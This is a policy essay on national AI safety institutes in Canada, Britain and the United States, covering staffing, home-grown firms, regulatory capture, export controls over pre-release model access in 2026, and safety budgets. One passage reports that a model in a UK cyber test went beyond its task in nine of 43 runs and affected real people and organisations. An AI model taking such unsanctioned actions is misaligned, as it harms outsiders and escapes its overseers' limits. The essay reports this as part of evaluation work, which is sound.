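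The institute received C$50 million over five years and was designed to leave most of the research to existing organizations. An office in the innovation ministry coordinates policy and deals with other countries. CIFAR received C$27 million of this to fund Canadian and foreign researchers who propose their own questions. The National Research Council, a government research agency, carries out projects that ministers choose, such as work on cybersecurity or with other countries' institutes. Both can draw on the three national AI institutes, in Edmonton, Montréal and Toronto.

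The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, contrasted Canada's institute with the British and American ones, which their governments set up partly to test models that companies submitted voluntarily. Canada also planned to test systems, but only as one of several kinds of project.

This was a sensible way for a country with Canada's universities to spend a small budget. Leading professors could contribute without leaving their laboratories, and the government did not have to rewrite its hiring rules. The drawback is that the government has less control, because a professor with a grant to study a question of their own choosing is not obliged to drop it when a developer offers a new model for two weeks of testing. At the launch, Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* welcomed the institute but questioned whether it would prioritize the gravest risks of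 the next generation of AI.

The institute's early record was mostly diplomatic. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, credited it with "a key role in shaping global collaboration" at the San Francisco meeting of November 2024. The institute was then little more than a week old, so the credit probably belongs to officials who had been preparing for months. The note still described both streams of research in the future tense.

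Meanwhile, Britain had been using Canadian expertise. Bengio had joined the British taskforce's advisory board by September 2023, fourteen months before Canada had its own institute, and he later led the international report on AI safety with help from the UK institute's staff. Similarly, the United States had more AI research than either country, yet its institute had only around a dozen staff in 2024.

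The comparison counts against the idea that research strength makes governments lead, although three countries are too few to isolate a cause and they differed in other ways. Sunak wanted a summit and put £100 million behind a taskforce, while Canada was pursuing a proposed AI law and a voluntary code for developers. The effect of research strength on the form of the institutes is easier to see. Canada routed its money through established research bodies, while Britain had one researcher in the ministry and built a team. A government that wants to test models needs access to enough good researchers, but they don't have to come from its own universities.

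### Whether a government can compete with companies for staff

The most practical objection to this reason is that companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models and can outbid any government for the rest. Tony Blair and William Hague said in 2023 that most of these people work for companies. Hogarth did not dispute that companies can outbid governments, and called the researchers he wanted "some of the hardest people to hire in the world". If the objection is right, a country's research strength mostly benefits the companies, and a safety institute will always be short of people who can do the work.

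The UK institute's growth shows that a government can recruit skilled AI researchers. It went from one researcher to over 100 technical staff in about three years, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credited it with attracting top talent despite paying less than the private sector. Some recruits had held senior jobs in industry, including Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that he moved partly because getting companies and governments to coordinate was important and under-resourced work. The institute's careers page also offers researchers freedom from product pressure and a chance to study several companies' models before release. That access depends on the companies, so losing it would probably make hiring harder as well.

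The institute has had more difficulty keeping senior people. Rajkumar left in August 2024, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported. Of the four research leaders the institute named that year, Geoffrey Irving and Gal are now listed on its website as former staff, and Jade Leung gave up the full-time post of chief technology officer in September 2026. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, succeeded Oliver Ilott as director on an interim basis, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026.

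These departures do not show that companies are outbidding the state. Leung stepped back for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and took on the new role of vice-chair at the institute alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford. Gal had kept a post at Oxford throughout. Some turnover is also intended, since the Civil Service Commission describes exceptions as a way to obtain specialist skills "for a fixed period". A better test would be the share of technical staff who leave each year and how many go to AI developers.

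An institute can do its job with a small fraction of the available talent, much as a tax authority can audit companies without employing most of the country's accountants. But those staff need current knowledge, and someone who left a leading laboratory in 2024 knows less each year about how such laboratories build their models. A steady exchange of staff with industry keeps the institute up to date. It also increases the risk of capture, because a tester who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it. From the start, the taskforce's staff were subject to the ministry's conflict-of-interest policy and the usual civil service rules on jobs after leaving. Such rules can catch an obvious conflict, but they are less effective against a tester who gives a possible future employer the benefit of the doubt.

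## Home-grown AI firms

Because so much AI expertise is inside companies, a government might expect to be better able to lead on safety if some of those companies are home-grown, meaning founded in its country. Britain claimed this advantage in 2023, citing Google DeepMind. Officials with such firms nearby should learn more about the technology and find it easier to control, but whether they do depends on much more than where the firms were founded.

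### Founding, staff, ownership and law

A politician who calls a company "ours" may mean that it was founded in the country, has its staff there, has its owners there, or is governed by the country's law.

Suppose two graduates start an AI developer in Lyon. A Texan company then buys it, most of the engineers move to Zurich, and it sells its models all over Europe. France can still claim the founding, but that has no effect on how the company behaves. Switzerland gets the engineers' income tax and the chance to hire a few of them into government. The Texan owners decide how much to spend on safety and when to release a model. A company usually has to obey the law wherever it is incorporated, employs people or sells, so the American government can give orders to the parent company, Swiss inspectors can visit the office, and the EU can set conditions for selling to Europeans.

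### DeepMind: founded in London, owned in California

Google bought DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, for about £400 million in January 2014. According to the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, the British government made no formal statement about the sale. The company came up in Parliament only once that year, in a general debate on research spending months after the deal. In 2018 Ian Hogarth, then an investor, asked in an essay whether the government should have blocked the sale and whether it should try to buy DeepMind back.

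The British government would have found it difficult to block Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. Ministers could then intervene in a takeover only on a few public-interest grounds, such as national security, and few people thought a start-up known for software that played video games raised any of them. Since 2022, buyers of companies doing certain kinds of AI work have had to notify the government, which can stop the sale. Blocking the DeepMind sale might also have been self-defeating, because DeepMind cited access to computing power as a reason for selling, and without Google's computers it might not have stayed at the frontier long enough to become a national asset.

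Britain still benefits considerably from DeepMind, although the company is American-owned. DeepMind supplies recruits to the UK institute, is subject to British law at its London offices, and accounts for much of Britain's standing in research. The AI Now Institute cited a Financial Times figure that Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers dropped by nearly three quarters, from 7.2% to 1.9%, when DeepMind was excluded.

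Britain cannot claim control. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the final say over budgets, computing power and releases. In 2023 Google also merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI laboratory, which made the company less distinctly British. American officials count it as theirs. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 press release from the American standards agency, included Google DeepMind among "leading U.S. AI labs". (The initials in the title belong to the US centre, although the Canadian institute shares them.)

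A research partnership of December 2025 better illustrates what Britain gets from DeepMind's presence. As described in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind promised British scientists priority access to several of its scientific tools, including one that interprets DNA and another that forecasts the weather. In 2026 the company would open its first automated laboratory in Britain, where robots would make and examine hundreds of materials a day. It would also work more closely with the UK institute on explaining how models reach their answers, on alignment (making models pursue what people intend) and on AI's effects on society.

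Only the work with the UK institute directly concerns frontier AI safety. The priority access was to scientific tools, which is different from letting the institute test an unreleased general-purpose model, and the announcement gave Britain no say over releases. The company offered the partnership as a "blueprint for other countries", so another government could presumably get something similar without hosting DeepMind's headquarters.

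### What domestic firms give a government

The clearest advantage of having AI firms at home is that the government can more easily make them obey its rules. A foreign developer that dislikes a country's rules can stop selling there, but a company whose owners, senior staff and assets are in the country cannot leave as easily. The government can sometimes also control what that company sells abroad. A very large market, like the EU's, is a partial substitute for having domestic firms.

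Domestic firms also give a government information that published papers rarely reveal, such as what a company's next model can do or what went wrong in training the last one. Officials learn this from executives and from staff who move between companies and government. Executives have good reason to keep their own government informed, since it has the most power to help or harm them.

A government can also bargain with a home-grown firm, offering contracts, visas, permission to build data centres and diplomatic support against foreign regulators in return for early access to models. But the firm has leverage too. If it employs thousands of people and investors treat it as a measure of the country's future, ministers will hesitate to do anything that might damage it.

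### The wish to protect a national champion

A national champion is a company whose success a government treats as the country's own. Having one can lead a government to oppose safety rules it might otherwise accept. The EU faced this problem in autumn 2023, during the final weeks of negotiations over its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models, and negotiators had been moving towards stricter rules for the most powerful ones.

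In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. They argued in a joint paper that the law should regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, initially without penalties.

According to press reports, Mistral, in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, were responsible for much of the French and German resistance. Their governments hoped both young companies would compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, campaigned against the draft rules. After the negotiations ended, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe might regulate things it would no longer invent.

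The evidence that the companies changed the governments' minds is circumstantial. The companies lobbied, and the governments took a position that suited them, but French governments have favoured industrial policy for decades and might have reached the same position without lobbying. Italy signed the paper too, although it had no developer of similar prominence. The governments' concern for European developers is easier to establish, because ministers expressed it openly.

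The resistance had a limited effect. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Office now enforces. Developers of these models have to provide some documentation, with exemptions for many open models of the kind Mistral was releasing. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing the models and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that few models from any country had reached at the time.

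In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also made a small investment in the company. This annoyed some members of the European Parliament, who had often heard appeals to European independence during the AI Act negotiations.

### The United States: from safety institute to industry's point of contact

Domestic firms are much easier to identify in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were founded there, do most of their work there, and are under American control and subject to American law. The effect of domestic firms on a safety institute should therefore be easiest to see there.

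In 2023 the Biden administration placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute reached its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

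President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to free AI companies from government constraints. He rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that countries would win the future "by building".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the institute a new mission in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre would stay within NIST and continue voluntary testing. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that omits loss of control. It would also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries.

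Two of the centre's other duties would make little sense in a country without leading AI firms. It became industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government, and it was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other countries. The officials who test American companies' models therefore also have to defend those companies abroad, which creates a conflict of interest.

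The centre has since changed its name again. In late November 2026, its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed nearly the same duties but referred to "SI" instead of "AI". This is probably because Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as described in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

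### The testing agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Developers often gave the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. This is valuable because a model that refuses every dangerous request reveals little about what it could do if somebody got round the refusals. The agreements also allowed tests in classified settings, where staff from other agencies could take part. The agreements did not give the centre control over releases, although the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) suggested that the reviews could still influence how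 and when models reached the public.

### The June 2026 order

By then the White House was planning something more formal, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials. Its staff briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans. Axios reported that the companies were cooperating, partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

The administration was also worried about holding the companies back. In May, Trump postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy over concerns that it might weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed a revised order on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compared the signed order with the May draft. The draft had allowed the government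 up to 90 days of early access, while the signed order allowed 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. The order told officials to design a voluntary process with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides this with the help of classified tests of hacking ability.
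2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. The threshold also depends only on hacking ability, so a model would not qualify for being unusually good at helping somebody make a biological weapon. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

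The order did not mention the US centre. The departments in charge had to consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. The centre had negotiated the testing agreements and done the evaluations, but an intelligence agency would decide which models to cover.

### How voluntary the review is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic returned them to the market only after weeks of negotiations. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary "in name only", because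 these events have shown every developer what the government can do.

That think tank often criticises Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a group that favours technological progress, reached much the same conclusion in June. The White House disagrees. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners who receive their most capable cyber models. An official responded that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

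A licensing system normally includes a duty to apply, a published standard and a power to refuse. The United States does not formally require developers to apply and has no published standard, but in June the government showed that it could stop a release. "De facto licensing" therefore reasonably describes how it treated Anthropic and OpenAI. It is less clear how the government would treat a smaller developer that never asked for a review.

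The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in early November the administration declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain because its institute relies on such sharing.

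### Which features depend on having the firms at home

| Feature of the American system | Does it depend on having leading firms at home? |
|---|---|
| Power to make a developer withdraw a model everywhere | Largely, since it requires authority over the developer itself |
| Tests of models without safeguards | Partly, since a foreign institute can obtain them by agreement |
| Early access cut from 90 days to 30 | Probably, since officials were weighing the interests of American developers |
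| Duty to resist foreign regulation | Yes |
| Home in a standards agency | No |
| NSA control over which models are covered | No, since it reflects a concern with security |
| Secrecy about the framework | No, since the administration could publish it |

The firms' presence therefore strengthened the government's powers but also made it more reluctant to use them. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat leading American models on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, expressed this reluctance in response. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, warning that other countries would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

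### The capture argument

Critics worry that a government this close to its AI companies will end up serving them. Set out in full, the argument for expecting capture runs as follows:

1. A safety institute cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer cooperates.
2. Officials who need a company's cooperation have a reason not to anger it.
3. If the company is home-grown, ministers also have a reason to want it to succeed.
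4. Officials under both pressures will tend to choose gentler tests, keep bad results quiet or give the company the benefit of the doubt.
5. An institute whose officials behave this way is captured.

Conclusion: a government with leading firms at home is likely to end up with a captured institute.

The first premise holds wherever access is voluntary, although a legislature could change that by giving the institute a right to see models. The second is plausible but incomplete, because companies can depend on officials too. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, it probably had more reason to fear the government than the government had to fear it. The US centre's duty to defend American technology abroad strongly supports the third premise.

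The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least evidence behind it. The centre's recent published assessments of individual models, as NIST lists them, are of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, while most of its evaluations of unreleased American models remain private. A captured institute might well publish in that pattern, but so might an honest one that had promised developers confidentiality and had orders to study foreign competitors. An outsider would need to know what the centre found in the American models, and whether the developers acted on it, to tell which kind of institute it is.

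Defenders of the arrangement can reply that testing requires a close relationship with developers. Developers would be unlikely to give models without safeguards to officials they distrusted, and an institute that kept its distance might be independent but uninformed. This is a good answer to anyone who wants the institute to avoid the companies altogether, but it doesn't refute the fourth premise, because an institute can need a close relationship and still be corrupted by it. Bank supervisors face the same difficulty, and some rotate their examiners so that nobody spends too long at one bank.

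Events in 2026 showed that an administration could also be harsh towards one developer and lenient towards another for reasons unrelated to safety, a danger missing from the capture argument. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards on military uses of its models when the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use the same power to hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

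Publishing the standard for review would make favouritism easier to detect. With a legal right of access, testers could press a company harder without fear of losing access to its next model. Ministers would still want their own country's companies to win under both measures.

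## Testing models made by foreign firms

The American government has legal authority over most of the companies that build frontier models, but Britain mostly has to ask those companies for access. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, though no law required them to. Early access means seeing a model before release, while priority access could mean only being among the first to get it afterwards.

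At Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test models before release, but the agreement was again not binding. The following April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to such testing. Anthropic did not share Claude 3.5 Sonnet until June 2024, a year after Sunak's announcement.

### How voluntary access works

The developer normally keeps the model on its own computers and lets the testers send it requests. The developer also chooses which version they test, with or without the public version's safeguards.

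*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one such test. The institute told Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

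Developers also control the timing. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the UK institute, the American government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get round its safeguards. A few weeks may be enough to strengthen a safeguard, but they leave little time to retrain a model.

The testers have become freer to publish. In May 2024 the institute released results for five models and identified them only by colours. In August 2026 it named Mythos 5 in an account of the model's unsanctioned actions, and in October it and Anthropic released separate analyses of the incident side by side. So the institute can publish findings that embarrass a developer and keep working with it. Outsiders still cannot tell what it has left out, either to avoid helping attackers or because a developer objected.

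Developers also benefit from these tests. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. A company would rather a government tester found such a gap than a criminal did. But companies can get similar help elsewhere, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that other public bodies and American nonprofits increasingly compete with the institute.

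### The June directive

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. Two days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. The control on access matters most for foreign testers. A British official who sends questions to a model in an American data centre never receives a copy of it, but under the letter Anthropic needed a licence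 to give that official access.

The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without any workaround. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the government had recalled a product over an ability that was already widely available.

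Britain had helped test the safeguards in question but received no exemption. The government of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied for one and was told there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The Commerce Department later allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut safety worldwide.

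The two countries' testers kept working together. On 23 July they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), the joint study of a Chinese model described earlier. They shared an interest in that model and did not need permission from any American company.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the UK institute had not received the model, although comparable American organisations had. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that British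 officials feared American developers were turning protectionist. The same week, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5.

Anthropic did not explain the decision. In the launch announcement, it limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said that it was working with the American government to add international partners. This suggests that Anthropic was not retaliating for the British institute's unflattering report on Mythos 5, published four weeks before the launch, because retaliation would not explain withholding the model from every other country as well.

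On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official justified the policy on the grounds that "they're American companies" and said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

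The official added that the policy applied to every new frontier model. If so, it may have covered Mythos 5.1 three weeks before anyone reported it, which would explain Anthropic's silence.

### The reversal in October

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its objection. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed the newspaper's account that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately, and that the institute could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

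The next day Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that ministers had spent several weeks in talks with the companies and the American government "to retain access" to models before release. The talks had run from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. The institute was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

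Much of this story comes from people who would not give their names:

| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| The June directive barred all foreign nationals | Anthropic, on the record |
| The UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch | The Financial Times. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for an American review | An unnamed US official and another unnamed person, in Politico. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
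| It did so "because they're American companies" | The same unnamed US official |
| The White House reversed its decision | The Telegraph. Trump's representatives and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters |
| Britain held talks "to retain access" and is testing Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan, on the record |

Narayan's careful use of "retain" implied that Britain had lost nothing, so he avoided admitting a loss or that Washington was responsible. The only model he named was Google's, whereas Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement does not settle whether those two had resumed sharing. Better evidence about OpenAI came on 1 December, when the UK institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards off.

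Press accounts also differ on how forcefully the White House intervened. Butcher wrote that it "ordered" companies to stop sharing, while a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), called the intervention a request. A company can lawfully refuse a request, although Anthropic had good reason to comply after what happened in June.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was 40 days, from its launch to the reported reversal. If open-weight models can match a closed model's hacking skills in as little as four months, a 40-day delay takes up a third of that time.

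### An institute that needs two permissions

In 2023, the obvious weakness of voluntary access was that a company might change its mind. Since the events of 2026, a second weakness is that a willing company may still need its own government's approval. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) described the institute's access as "a system of patronage" that depended on American companies and now, officials suspected, on the American government.

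Skilled staff help Britain get permission from companies, which value good testing, but they help much less in getting it from Washington. In June and September the obstacle was that the testers were foreign, and nobody in Washington is reported to have complained about the quality of their work. When access was at risk, British ministers had to recover it through diplomacy. This dependence gives Washington leverage whenever Britain proposes rules that American companies dislike.

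A government can therefore lead on testing models made by firms it does not govern, but it cannot guarantee that it will continue to. An institute in this position needs someone who can negotiate with foreign governments as well as companies, and enough other work to stay useful if its access stops. It also must not promise ministers that it will have access to every important model.

### A legal duty to submit models

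Parliament could require developers to give the institute their models before release. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The plans he outlined for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that day concerned reports of serious incidents and near misses, which reach the government after something has gone wrong. The clause the government tabled that month would go much further by creating a broad power to inspect and test AI companies' systems. A separate bill on the most powerful models remains postponed.

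If a law required developers only to provide access to their models, a company could comply by handing over the public version, with its safeguards, the day before launch. A useful law would set a minimum testing period before launch, require a version without safeguards, and protect the company's secrets.

The main objection is that British law cannot override American law. If the US government forbids an American company to share a model and the British government requires it, the company will almost certainly obey the US government. If Britain had imposed such a duty in June, the only effect would have been to put Anthropic in breach of it.

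In September, however, the obstacle was apparently a request from the White House. A company that wants to share a model can more easily decline such a request if another country's law requires it to share. A legal duty would also bind developers that were reluctant for their own reasons. Most leading developers have British offices and customers, so they could not ignore a fine.

Some developers might accept mandatory testing. Amodei had asked for it, and in June Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. Neither statement amounts to support for a separate British test, and a company might reasonably worry about having to repeat the testing in twenty countries.

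The June directive may also have made voluntary testing less attractive everywhere. An anonymous lawyer asked in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) why a developer would work with the American government if it thought that inaccurate tests could lead to such drastic action. If developers come to share this view, governments that rely on voluntary testing will get to test fewer models, and the case for making testing mandatory will become stronger.

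### Conditions on selling in the national market

A government could instead let companies refuse a test but bar untested models from sale. The regulator would then only have to police its own market, rather than enforce an order against a company abroad. The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on companies that sell AI in the EU.

Britain's market is much smaller, and a developer might launch there late or not at all. British users would then lose access to the best models, while everyone else, including attackers, kept it. The government's own security would suffer too. Narayan told Parliament that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments. More than a hundred technology executives made a similar complaint about the American ban in June, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

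Britain could reduce this risk by asking little of developers. A developer might tolerate a three-week test in order to sell to British banks and hospitals, particularly if several countries accepted the same test. But a condition on sales gives a developer no reason to submit a model that it does not sell in Britain. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Somebody abroad could still use such a model against Britain.

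### An agreement between governments

Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that countries negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This remedy most directly addresses the two interruptions in 2026, because both appear to have started with the US government.

An agreement could give the UK institute's staff a standing exemption from export controls. The Commerce Department made exceptions for named organisations in June, when it let Anthropic supply trusted partners. If American officials want to secure their own systems first, the agreement could give them a fixed number of days to do so before British testers get the model. Britain would then have to wait, but it would know when its access would begin.

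The objection is that the American government may not honor an agreement. The two countries signed a memorandum on joint testing of AI models in April 2024, and it did not prevent either interruption. The administration reversed its June decision in under three weeks and its September decision in about the same time, and it could abandon an agreement just as quickly. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it.

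An agreement can still be useful even if it is breakable. American officials can now interrupt British testing with a private request to two companies, without having to explain why. Under an agreement, they would have to break a public commitment to an ally, or at least invoke an exception to it. British and American intelligence agencies have shared secrets under written agreements since the 1940s, despite many changes of government and some serious quarrels. That arrangement has lasted largely because both sides gained from it, so Britain's best protection would be to keep producing findings that the American government wants.

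### Work on open-weight models

The institute can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's 2023 founding document, included open-source systems in the institute's remit. Testers with a downloaded copy can also remove the model's safeguards or examine its internal workings, which developers of closed models seldom allow.

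Open-weight models are behind the frontier. Barry's comparison for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK institute's own estimate is similar. An institute that could test only open models would usually discover a dangerous ability after several companies already had it.

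For some purposes that is soon enough. Many criminals will use whatever they can download, so a test of the best open model shows what defenders face now. Researchers can also develop a new test on open models and run it on a closed one as soon as they get access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest further work of this kind, including ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

But testers with only open models would have had no warning of the latest jump in hacking ability. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, without human help. If open models remain about six months behind, these testers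 would probably not have seen this ability until well into 2027.

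## Public and private investment

Britain cannot decide whether an American company shares a model, but it can decide how much to spend on testing. Ministers who claim leadership often cite large sums, and they tend to combine private investment in AI companies, public spending on computing power and industry, and public spending on safety. Only the last of these pays people to look for dangers in frontier models.

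### Why investment in AI is not investment in safety

Private investors fund AI companies in the hope of making a profit. A government can encourage this investment and later tax the companies, but it has no say in how they spend the money. The companies spend some of it on their own safety teams and much of the rest on products and the computers that run them. More private investment probably makes a safety institute's job harder, because the institute then has more models to test.

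Ministers control public spending on computing power and industry, but they mostly use it to help researchers and companies build and use AI. In June 2026 a minister answered a House of Lords question about AI and national security by praising the UK institute and citing £1.6 billion for "sovereign AI capabilities". That total consists of £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for an AI hardware plan, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Neither sum is a budget for testing models. UKRI, the country's main research funder, has also committed £1.6 billion to AI over the four years to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

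These sums are a poor guide to safety spending, as in the United States. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, while Congress gave the US centre at most $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The ratio of private investment to the centre's budget was about 28,600 to 1, compared with roughly 67 to 1 in Britain.

### Is Britain third?

Private investment figures support Britain's 2023 claim to rank third in AI. British AI companies attracted $4.4 billion in 2022, less than a third of China's total and less than a tenth of America's. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported these figures from Stanford University's AI Index.

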